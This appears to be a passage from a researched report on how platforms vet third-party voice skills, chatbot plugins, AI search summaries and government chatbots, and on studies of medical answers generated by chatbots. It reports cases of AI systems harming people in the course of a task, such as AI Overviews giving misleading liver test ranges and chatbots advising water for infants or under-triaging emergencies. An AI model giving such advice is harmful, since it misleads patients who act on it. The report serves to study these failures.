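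Most of the offences were minor. Young and colleagues found 3,464 skills that asked for a good rating, which Amazon forbids, and 1,709 health skills that lacked the required disclaimer. Another 623 skills outside the health and children's categories had missing, incomplete or false privacy policies. Only 177 skills, about one in 300, gave replies that both the software and at least two of three human readers labelled toxic. Among the 3,617 children's skills, 244 broke a rule. Four of these gave toxic replies, and 12 announced that they contained mature content, which should have been easy for a reviewer to catch.

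These counts are incomplete. For most skills the software went no more than seven exchanges deep, and when the researchers checked 100 random skills by hand, they found 11 offenders, of which the software had caught nine. The software also didn't check for misleading information, so a health skill with a proper disclaimer and dangerously wrong advice would have passed. The figures are counts of skills, so they don't show how often users heard a bad reply.

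Many of the minor violations probably happened because developers did not know the specific rules. *SkillScanner* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 34 skill developers. Nearly all said they knew that Amazon had rules, but only 13 recognised that a skill may not ask for a five-star rating, and only one knew that it may not offer to predict a baby's sex. The paper also found violations in 42 code examples from what appeared to be Alexa's official accounts, and other developers had copied them into their own skills. When a form asks developers whether they have followed the rules, even honest answers are therefore weak evidence.

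### How much it mattered

Amazon told the Clemson researchers that it had added certification checks, and Google said that it would keep improving its processes. *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon*, an article on the news site Voicebot, accepted that the process was easy to fool but argued that ordinary users probably needn't worry, because Amazon checks skills after publication, complaints make it more likely to catch a bad one, and hardly anyone finds an obscure skill.

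That argument is fairly convincing for any single rogue skill. When several skills shared a name, Alexa opened the one with the most ratings, so a new skill started out ranked last. In some cases, though, the top skill had only 11 or 15 ratings, which an attacker could have beaten with a few fake ones. Popular skills did break rules, but the most popular one that Young and colleagues mention, a collection of annoying sounds with 12,796 ratings, had only asked users for a five-star rating.

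But obscurity protects users only when they have to choose a skill by name. If the assistant itself answers "tell me a joke", everyone who asks gets that feature, so a bad reply reaches many more people. Users were also not especially wary. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, 71% of 101 Alexa users and 90% of 102 Google users said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content.

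Cheng and colleagues suggest that Google's stricter review also helps to explain why it had 114 children's actions when Amazon had 3,401. Many of Amazon's were of little value, but a smaller store covers fewer requests.

### Approving a text or approving a supplier

For most of what a skill might say, certification was approval of the developer, although it looked like approval of the content. A reviewer hears a few of the skill's replies on one day and relies on the developer's competence and honesty for the rest, both then and later. An editor who approves a joke, by contrast, has read the words the user will hear, and the approval holds until the joke or its meaning changes.

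Approving suppliers instead of individual answers can be worthwhile. A taxi company can't submit its answers in advance, because they depend on where its cars are, and a well-known company has a reputation to protect. But the platform then needs to know who the supplier is, how it checks its own content, and how quickly it can correct a mistake. Alexa's store was weak on the most basic of these, the supplier's identity. *Hey Alexa, is this skill safe?*, an audit of 90,194 skills, found several limitations in the vetting, and The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021) reported that one of them let developers publish under any name.

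Many skills did not need this kind of trust. The developer of a skill with 200 animal facts could have submitted all 200, and Amazon could have stored that copy and read from it. The developer could not then have hidden branches or changed a fact without Amazon knowing. Seymour and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for skills in general, in which the platform would run the code and certify every change, and developers would supply a map of the possible conversations. They acknowledge that updates would take longer and that a skill could still fetch unsuitable material from elsewhere.

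Amazon's present rules are stricter about who the supplier is. Its *Policy Requirements for Alexa Skills* permits only developers approved by Amazon to publish custom skills for children. It also forbids unmoderated user-generated content. A skill may search one particular online resource but not the web in general, though the contents of that resource can still change.

### Apps inside chatbots

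Review is harder for the newer stores, because a model may write the answer after the review. OpenAI prohibited bots meant for romantic companionship in an earlier store, which offered customised versions of ChatGPT, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several chatbots there by searching for "girlfriend".

OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced a new review process that December. The company now calls these apps plugins. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a chatbot's model call tools on someone else's server. The model writes its reply using the result the server sends back, so the user may read a sentence that neither the developer nor OpenAI has seen.

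OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a plugin to suit general audiences, including users aged 13 to 17, and forbid plugins aimed at younger children. They also ban advertising and require each tool to work as described. Developers submit test prompts with the responses they expect, and OpenAI may reject a plugin if the results don't match.

OpenAI has dealt with some of the weaknesses of Alexa's review. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* make publishers verify their identity. OpenAI also stores each tool's definition, including its description and the inputs it accepts, and periodically compares it with what the server offers. It holds back any new or changed definition until automated checks approve it. But OpenAI keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", so a developer can change the code or the live results, such as the jokes an approved joke tool returns,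 without another review if they still fit the definition.

Reviewing every change would be slow. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer hesitated to make small improvements for fear of waiting another 90 days for approval. A later reply said publication had become much faster.

Amazon's updated assistant, Alexa+, at first worked with fairly few outside services, including Uber, OpenTable and Ticketmaster. T3's *Alexa+ just got a major free update* reports that Amazon is now using MCP to add more. According to Amazon's *Build Alexa+ Add-ons*, software generates a set of test conversations, which the developer can extend, and Amazon's team then checks the add-on against a list of requirements. Developers must also submit updates for certification, but the add-on's answers still come from the developer's own service.

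Under Amazon's *Policy Requirements* for these add-ons, every response must be safe and appropriate for a general audience, and no add-on may target children. Medical information must name an established medical source and come with a disclaimer. Amazon rejects add-ons that only pass questions to another company's language model, but it accepts generated answers if the add-on contributes something of its own. Nobody can read every response such an add-on might give, so in practice Amazon relies on the supplier's promise to follow the rules, which it can enforce when it learns of a breach.

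Test prompts can also miss what other users will see. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertising on public MCP servers, but did not test any store's review. They found evidence of it on only 0.57% of 101,363 servers, but just 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored. They then repeated and varied their questions to 171 tools that returned ads. When they repeated a question, the ads had an overlap of 0.94 (1 means identical). The overlap fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic, and by 0.40 when they changed only what the user wanted, for example by asking to buy something. A reviewer who asked only general questions could therefore approve a server without seeing the ads it shows to shoppers.

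A chatbot's model can read what a tool returns before answering, a safeguard the old Alexa lacked because a skill's reply went straight to the user. A good current model would very probably refuse to pass on hate speech or the penny challenge, which may protect users better than certification did. But the model can also reword or shorten a harmless answer, including a joke the developer has carefully checked. A team that wants users to get the exact words it approved has to store those words and deliver them without letting a model rewrite them.

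## Can web answers be made safe by policy or by approved sources?

A team can store exact words only for questions it can foresee, and a search engine gets far too many different questions for that. Companies have therefore tried two looser controls. One is a policy on when to put an answer at the top of the page and when to show only links. The other is an allowlist of sources for a model that writes the answer. Most evidence on how well these controls work comes from health questions and government-run chatbots.

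### Rules about when to answer

Since 2014, Google has shown featured snippets, which are passages from web pages displayed in a box above the ordinary results. The passage Alexa read to the ten-year-old was similar. Google's published rules exclude snippets that are dangerous, hateful or sexually explicit, and medical ones that contradict scientific consensus. These rules don't apply to ordinary links to the same pages. The stricter standard for snippets makes sense because a reader may take the box for Google's own answer. But software applies the rules, and nobody checks a snippet before it appears. Google removes what the software misses only after learning of the problem.

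In August 2022 Google began checking whether sources agree on an answer. Moon, in *Google's Search AI Now Looks for General Consensus*, explains that the software compares the short answer in large type above a snippet with other high-quality pages, and can recognize the same fact stated in different words. Google also reduced snippets for questions with a false premise. Its example was a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which had returned the date of Lincoln's assassination.

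Agreement between sources is a sensible test for a date or a boiling point, but it is less useful for instructions. News reports about the penny stunt presumably all described it the same way, so comparing them would have confirmed the passage that Alexa read out.

For common illnesses, Google went further and used vetted content. In February 2015 it began to show panels listing a condition's symptoms and usual treatments. A team of doctors compiled the facts, and doctors at Google and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, checked them. The panels covered roughly 400 conditions at first and more than twice as many by that autumn. A few hundred entries can cover many searches because so many people look up the same illnesses. But the panels only describe what an illness is generally like, so they don't tell someone what their own blood test results mean.

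Pinterest, a site where people collect and share images, restricted the sources. It had first blocked searches about vaccines because so many of the results were misleading. In August 2019 it began to answer searches such as "measles" and "vaccine safety" only with posts from public health bodies, including the World Health Organization, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also turned off comments and recommendations on these posts.

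Pinterest users saw the organisations' own words, so there was no risk of a model introducing errors. But they could no longer see other parents' accounts of a vaccination, including the honest ones. Pinterest could accept that loss fairly easily because few people depend on it for medical advice. Google would give up much more if it did the same for every health search.

### Rocks and glue

An AI Overview is a summary that a language model writes above Google's search results, with links to supporting pages. Google announced the feature for everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within a couple of weeks, users were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on pizza.

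Google (2024) explained that it had built the overviews to show only information "backed up by top web results", and that they therefore rarely made things up. The two famous errors are consistent with this, because in both cases the model seems to have reproduced its source faithfully. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Few people had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so the search found a satirical article that a geological software provider had republished on its website. A person approving sites one at a time might well have accepted that company as an authority on rocks.

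Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions that should not produce an overview, and it limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice. It stopped showing overviews for kinds of question where they had not proved helpful. It already aimed to show none for hard news, and it added further restrictions for health without describing them in detail. Google said it looks for changes that improve many queries at once, rather than only fixing them one by one.

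According to the same post, Google had found a breach of its content policy on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Because the figure counts unique queries, a question typed by a million people counts once. It also covers only the policy breaches that Google found, such as potentially harmful or obscene answers, and would not necessarily include an ordinary factual error. The rate sounds close to the standard a cautious team would want for a feature with ten million answers a day, but these limits mean it can't show that the overviews met that standard. Google said its tests found the overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, but it gave no accuracy rate for either.

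### The liver test ranges

A case from January 2026 shows that an answer can be dangerous without obviously breaking such a policy. Liver function tests are blood tests that doctors use to look for liver disease. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that The Guardian searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and found that Google's AI overview gave ranges without allowing for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* adds medication and existing illnesses to the missing factors.

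British charities had already documented the problem in May 2025, in a report they did not publish until January 2026. *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, which the Patient Information Forum compiled with two cancer and end-of-life charities, found that the summary was accurate only for adult men. Three of the summary's references were American and one was Indian. Both countries use different standards from the UK, so their figures could differ from the British ones by up to a factor of ten.

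Even the right range would have needed a warning, because some people with serious liver disease have normal results and may skip a follow-up appointment if they feel reassured. Other readers may worry for nothing, since a fifth of people whose results fall outside the range have a completely healthy liver.

After the Guardian's report, Google removed the overviews for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Slightly different searches using the test's usual abbreviation, such as "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced them. Google had withdrawn the answer from two phrasings but not from other searches with the same intent, which is a routing error. It told the newspaper it was reviewing the new examples.

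Google would not discuss individual removals. It said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples, that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", and that high-quality websites supported it. This may well be true of the liver ranges, which were correct for some adults in some countries. But Google's reply doesn't address the charities' complaint that readers could not tell whether the numbers applied to them.

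A summary can link to good sources and still be wrong. According to Business Standard, Google also told the Guardian that it had left overviews on cancer and mental health in place because they linked to well-known and reputable sources. Yet one overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Patient Information Forum calls this the exact opposite of the recommendations, because many of these patients need such food to keep their weight up for treatment.

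The removals seem to have led to a broader change. By the end of January, the British Liver Trust (2026) had reported that Google had adjusted its summaries on liver blood tests, though the charity still expected differently worded searches to bring up misleading summaries. It also cited a survey in which 49% of the forum's members had seen inaccuracies about their own subject in AI Overviews. That figure counts organisations that had ever noticed an error, so it doesn't measure how often the overviews are wrong.

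Google could stop summarising health searches entirely, as the charities had asked it to in the UK until the problems were solved. But Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that the two liver searches now showed short excerpts from ordinary results instead, and an excerpt can leave out age and sex as easily as a summary can. Some users would ask a chatbot. OpenAI said that month that more than 40 million people a day were sending ChatGPT questions about healthcare. Withholding summaries is safest when users have somewhere better to go, such as a doctor or a good health service website, and actually go there.

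A simpler remedy is a warning. Google has said that its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. But Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the Guardian found no disclaimer where users first see medical advice. A general disclaimer would have helped only a little with the liver ranges. Users needed the specific warning that a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease, and someone had to know enough to include it.

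### Google's practice in late 2026

Google still summarises health searches. In November 2026 it published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a guide for website owners on how it picks the pages behind an AI answer. Schwartz (2026) quotes the steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google takes the ranked results of an ordinary search, makes sure they are relevant, and passes snippets from them to the model, which may run further searches on parts of the question. The model then writes the answer from what it has found and links to pages that support it. Google applies further checks before showing the result.

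This approach retrieves web pages and generates an answer from them. Google picks pages that rank well for the search, whether or not they are on a list of approved medical publishers. This lets it cover nearly every subject and keep up with new pages, which no hand-made list could do, but Google can't know in advance which site a health answer will rely on.

Children's searches are a second point of dispute. In July 2026 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated the AI features of Google Search an "unacceptable risk" for children. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts, with Google's explicit-content filter on, and analysed over 2,100 AI responses. They found instructions for making deepfakes, poor handling of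 mental health crises, and inaccuracies.

Google replied in a statement that the report used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). This is a reasonable objection to reading the results as a failure rate, because the researchers did not randomly sample what children type. It is a weaker defence of the answers themselves, because a child in a crisis may well type something ambiguous, and a feature that millions of children can reach will receive many strange questions.

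Outside pressure on Google is growing. In June, Bonk (2026) reported that a German court had held the company liable for false answers in AI Overviews (*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). The ruling gives Google a financial reason, at least in Germany, to be more selective about when its model answers. In November the liver charity, now called Liver UK (2026), joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in an open letter asking the UK's AI minister for safety standards for AI health information and for answers based on trusted UK sources.

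They also want someone to monitor the effects on patients, which is very difficult now. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance harms someone, there is no record of it outside the platform and the user has no way to report it. The charities found the liver error because they happened to search for their own subject. With a fixed list of answers, an outside doctor could at least read the whole list.

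### What approved sources can fix

The charities' proposal amounts to a source allowlist. How much it would help depends on what went wrong. The answer may rest on a source that is bad or unsuited to the user, the model may misreport a good source, or the people who choose or write the sources may have a stake in the answer.

An allowlist works best against bad or unsuitable sources. Several examples from Patient Information Forum involve such sources. Results for migraine searches listed drugs that are not available in Britain, or used American brand names for drugs that are. A search for uveal melanoma, a rare eye cancer, led first to a 2016 medical journal article and then to Wikipedia, and missed the current national guidelines. Overviews recommended very low-calorie diets to people with eating disorders, which the charity Mind attributes to the amount of poor nutrition advice online.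 If Google had restricted the model to good British health sites, most of these answers would probably have been better.

Such a list already exists in the forum's certification scheme, the PIF TICK, which covers 150 organisations. YouTube uses it as a basis for deciding which health videos to feature. The forum's members are hardly neutral, since half of the organisations at its March 2025 meeting had lost web traffic and most of those blamed AI Overviews. They may still be right about which sources are good, but certification approves the organisation, much as Amazon's review of skills in effect approved the developer.

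Even a perfect list of approved sources would not prevent the next group of errors. One overview treated secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as a stage that follows primary progressive, presumably because of the names. They are separate diagnoses with different treatments. Another overview gave the length of mania as a week, which is the minimum for a diagnosis. A third included the claim that the Lullaby Trust, a charity for safe infant sleep, had worked with a manufacturer on a baby bed. The charity had never worked with the company and could find no page containing that claim.

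The MS Society corrected an error in Google's overview by publishing a web page that answered the exact question. In effect, it wrote a vetted answer and relied on Google's model to repeat it. The charity had noticed the error only by chance, and says that charities can't keep finding and correcting errors this way.

Source quality and the fidelity of claims to their sources are different problems, so a team has to measure them separately. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) treats them as two research questions. Bonk mentions a recent study that found AI Overviews regularly contain facts that the cited pages don't support. A high score for source quality could therefore hide a poor score for fidelity.

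New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in October 2023 to help business owners, used the city's own web pages as its approved sources from the start. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found it telling employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in New York, and the city itself publishes guidance on the rights of voucher holders. A landlord who followed the chatbot's answer could have broken the law on what looked like the city's advice. The reporters chose important questions rather than a random sample, so their findings can't be used to estimate an error rate.

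The British government was more cautious with GOV.UK Chat, which answers from the pages of GOV.UK, its main website. It tried the chatbot on about 1,000 people before deciding whether to go further. In January 2024 it reported that nearly 70% had found the answers useful, but that the answers were not accurate enough for an official site. A few contained invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Users who don't know the rules can find an answer useful without being able to tell whether it is accurate.

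Both projects used models from 2023. Current models follow a source much more closely, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a new system would fail. They are better evidence that official sources alone don't make answers safe, and that a pilot with real users is a cheap way to find out whether a system's answers are.

### America.gov

The largest test so far of limiting a chatbot to approved sources began on 29 September 2026, when the White House launched America.gov, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), the chatbot answers in plain language from about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages it has used. It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration, which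 handles much of the government's purchasing and property, runs it.

On its first day, the US government's new AI chatbot contradicted the president. When asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, which Donald Trump falsely claims to have won, it replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and used the name Department of Defense, although Trump now prefers Department of War. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that its answers generally relied on evidence from government records, even where those contradicted the administration.

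Then some of the answers changed. The Associated Press reported that the chatbot refused "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. At about 9:15 the next morning, a reporter named Lotz asked who had won in 2020 and was told only that the chatbot did not provide "political commentary, including election results". Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that a colleague in Arkansas was still being told that Joe Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting that answer again too. Throughout, the chatbot rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever.

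Somebody in the White House may have given an order, but the pattern is too patchy to prove it. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel agency, told Lotz that chance may determine how a model handles a question that is borderline too political. The two models may also handle it differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a foundation for the independent evaluation of AI, agreed that chance could explain the pattern, but said the hidden instructions could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about those instructions.

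A list of fixed answers would have been more consistent, since every user would have received the same reply about the 2020 election and anyone could have seen when it changed. But someone in the administration would have had to approve that reply in advance, and it is hard to imagine this White House approving a statement that Trump lost. The model gave the right answer because government records supported it and nobody had written the reply beforehand. When the curator can't be trusted on a subject, a generator with a large and varied archive can give more truthful answers than a vetted list.

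The remaining control is over which questions the chatbot answers. Outsiders can inspect the 29,000 websites but not the instructions that determine when it refuses. Refusing election questions is a defensible rule for a service meant to help people with passports and benefits, but it looks less defensible when the refusals begin just after the chatbot's answers have embarrassed the president.

Health is a harder test, because official health advice has become political. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong. She points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines.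 Her test is too small to show that errors are rare. Even if all 37 answers had been correct, the error rate could still have been about 8%, by the rule of three.

The consequences of a mistake will grow. America.gov currently gives only information and links, but in 2027 people are due to start using it to apply for services such as Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

### A curator with an interest

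The same design studio had already built a site with far less control over its answers. RealFood.gov presents the administration's dietary guidelines, and in February 2026 it invited visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* reports that the link led to the public version of Grok. Visitors could ask a few questions without signing up, but at busy times they had to sign up to use the chatbot at all. After the reporter asked about this, the site replaced the word "Grok" with "AI" but kept the link.

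Grok, an open chatbot, answered questions about the guidelines officials had written. The government did not say what safeguards it had put in place, and a White House official said that people could use any AI model they liked. Grok's advice about vegetables may well have been sensible, but a visitor arriving from a government page could easily mistake it for official advice. America.gov also uses Grok, so the two sites differ mainly in the restriction on sources and any instructions the government adds.

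The link could also benefit xAI, Musk's company, which sells Grok plans for up to $300 a month and by default trains its models on what people type. Donald Moynihan, a public policy professor, told Nextgov/FCW that the arrangement "trades on public trust in the government" to win users for the richest man in the world. The administration did not say why it had chosen Grok.

Commercial search has a similar conflict. In 2025 the Patient Information Forum worried that the many AI summaries on health could open the way to health advertising. In October 2026 Google confirmed that ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, could now include certain pharmaceutical products (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*). Google can now earn money from drug ads in the same features that summarise medical advice, so a policy of showing fewer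 health summaries would cost it more than before. The change is not evidence that advertisers influence the answers.

A source can also change after someone has approved it. Until November 2025, the CDC stated on its autism and vaccines page that vaccines do not cause autism. Under Kennedy, the agency rewrote the page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading with an asterisk, and explained in a note that it had done so because of an agreement with the chairman of the Senate's health committee.

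No new finding had prompted the change. Large studies had looked for a link between vaccination and autism and found none, though studies can never rule out every possible effect. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own inquiry had still produced no evidence of a link in August 2026. The same month, *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that he had made false or misleading claims on television about the science of autism and vaccination.

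A team would have had excellent reasons to approve the CDC's site in 2019, when Pinterest chose it for vaccine searches. Because an allowlist names publishers, it would still have covered the CDC's page after the page was rewritten. A model that used only the rewritten page and reported it perfectly would have misled parents. On this question, a model that drew on the whole medical literature would probably have given a better answer.

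A team can protect itself to some extent by approving pages instead of whole sites, keeping a dated copy of each page, and letting the model use a new version only after a person has reviewed the changes. This is manageable for a few hundred pages of first-aid advice but not for 29,000 websites, and the delay would also hold up genuine corrections, such as a drug recall. The team can also require several independent bodies to agree. Pinterest's list also included the American Academy of Pediatrics, which went on recommending childhood vaccines after the CDC had changed its page. Software can detect when approved sources disagree, but somebody with medical knowledge has to decide what to tell the user.

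## Are vetted answers better than generated ones for medical questions?

A team can have the assistant read an approved page aloud instead of having a model draw on it to write an answer. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and Amazon arranged this for Alexa in 2019. Most assistants have since moved towards generated medical answers. Researchers have measured how often those answers could do harm, but far fewer have compared them with vetted text.

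### From NHS pages to generated answers

In July 2019 the British government announced that Alexa would answer questions such as "how do I treat a migraine?" with information from the NHS website, which it hoped would help elderly and blind people in particular (*NHS health information available through Amazon's Alexa*, 2019). According to a government blog post, *Making NHS UK available everywhere* (2019), the NHS was paying nothing and giving Amazon no patient data, and Alexa was never intended to replace a visit to a family doctor or an emergency department.

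The NHS already supplied its text free to more than 1,500 organisations, on condition that they changed nothing. Lake explains in *How we are talking to Alexa* that the NHS let Amazon change only what speech required. A bulleted list works badly when read aloud, and a listener can't see the colours and layout that mark the urgent parts of a page. The NHS also put its text into Alexa's core knowledge instead of publishing a skill, because the people it most wanted to reach would never have looked for one.

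Lake, who worked on the NHS website, kept trying to stop people from calling the Alexa service "advice". It did not attempt triage (judging how urgently someone needs care). Alexa could list the symptoms of chickenpox but not diagnose it in a particular child.

Microsoft uses vetted text to supplement generated answers. Digital Health Insights (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had licensed consumer health content from Harvard Medical School for its assistant, Copilot. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting health section, which generates answers with links to credible organisations and shows "expert‑written answer cards from Harvard Health" alongside them. Most of the text users read is generated by a model. They "may sometimes" see the Harvard material, according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*.

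Amazon has moved further from its 2019 design, in which Alexa gave everyone the same NHS text. Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* describes an assistant that reviews a patient's diagnoses, medications and history before it answers, and can pass the patient to a clinician.

### How often are generated answers unsafe?

Nobody knows how often a chatbot's medical answer injures someone. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a blood clot in the lung. The family of a Seattle woman, who died from epilepsy after tapering off her medication, alleges that the chatbot gave her dangerous advice. Even if courts uphold both claims, two cases can't show how often such injuries happen. Researchers have therefore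 rated answers by the harm they could cause.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four public chatbots on 222 short questions in late 2024. A typical one was "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Physicians judged whether each answer was as good as a specialist's written reply, without knowing which chatbot had produced it. The share of answers that fell short ranged from 21.6% for Anthropic's Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama. Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13.5% of answers contained something that could hurt a patient who acted on it.

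Only one physician rated each answer, and all four models are long out of date, so the kinds of mistake matter more than the percentages. Several answers recommended giving infants water, which can kill a young baby. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not check that the object wasn't a button battery, which a doctor would want to rule out because it needs urgent removal. A good leaflet would include both warnings, because its author knows that some readers have newborns and some are wrong about what the child swallowed. But the most common fault was answering without first asking about the patient, and a leaflet has the same limitation.

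All four chatbots failed on nine of the questions, including how to treat hypothermia and what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. These questions are common enough that a team could have a doctor write the answers.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the NOHARM benchmark from 100 harder cases, based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. They used AI models to propose actions for each case and merged the suggestions into 4,249 options. Three physicians scored every option from 1 to 9. Leaving out an option that scored 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Software then compared each system's written plan with the scored options.

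In the latest version, with tests from mid-2026, the plans could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The grading was strict enough that a plan could lose marks for not mentioning a follow-up visit that a doctor would take for granted.

The safest systems were four commercial tools for clinicians, which search medical articles or guidelines before composing an answer. This is close to generating answers from approved sources, and as a group the tools did better than the best general models. The sources may not explain the whole difference, since the companies had probably also tuned the tools' instructions for medical work.

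Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. Declining to answer is therefore a risky fallback when the person has nobody else to ask. The cases came from doctors puzzled enough to consult a specialist, so inaction would presumably do less harm across the questions the public asks.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether the consumer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recognises urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors came from one asthma case. In another 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke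 and meningitis, it never recommended too little care. The product seems to have recognised classic emergencies but underestimated one that was still getting worse.

All these researchers wrote or selected the questions themselves. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) instead paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories, which contained 15,555 real conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from a different company, scored each reply's safety from 1 to 7, based on how likely and severe any harm would be and how well the reply guarded against it. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

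Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. It was 8% to 12% for general health information, but 40% to 48% for questions about living with a condition. This weakens the case for vetted text, which is best suited to the general questions on which ChatGPT was already safest.

The high-risk share also rose as OpenAI upgraded its main model, at least until GPT-5.2:

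| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

Differences in people or subjects don't fully explain the rise. Among 240 users who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the high-risk share went from 19.0% to 27.8%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't say why, and they claim only that risk did not decline. The rise may have happened because newer models refuse less often and keep conversations going longer. Each conversation is scored by its worst reply, so a longer one has more chances to be flagged, even if it is also more useful. The GPT-5.2 figures are based on between 30 and 282 conversations per country, and the data end in February 2026, so they don't cover later models.

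A high-risk score also doesn't mean that a user was harmed. A language model assigned the scores, and nobody followed up with the users. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a definite fault in every one, such as giving drug doses for a pregnant woman without suggesting that she consult anyone. Most of the flags were therefore probably not false alarms, but the review doesn't show how many users followed the advice or what they would have done without it.

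### What happens when people use the answers

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* notes that health authorities around the world are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, which appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026, suggests that a model's medical knowledge is a poor guide to how well that would work. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a medical problem and asked what it might be and how urgently to seek care. Some participants used one of three chatbots. The rest used whatever they normally would, often a search engine or the NHS website.

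When Bean and colleagues gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people using their usual sources. Users left out important details and sometimes did not use a correct suggestion. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* adds that tests with simulated patients had not predicted how poorly real people would do.

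The models in that trial date from 2024, and a current one would probably ask for more of the missing details. Users may still not use what it tells them, and even doctors have this problem. Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians write plans for NOHARM cases, some of them with access to GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but they left out many of its good suggestions and scored below leading models working alone.

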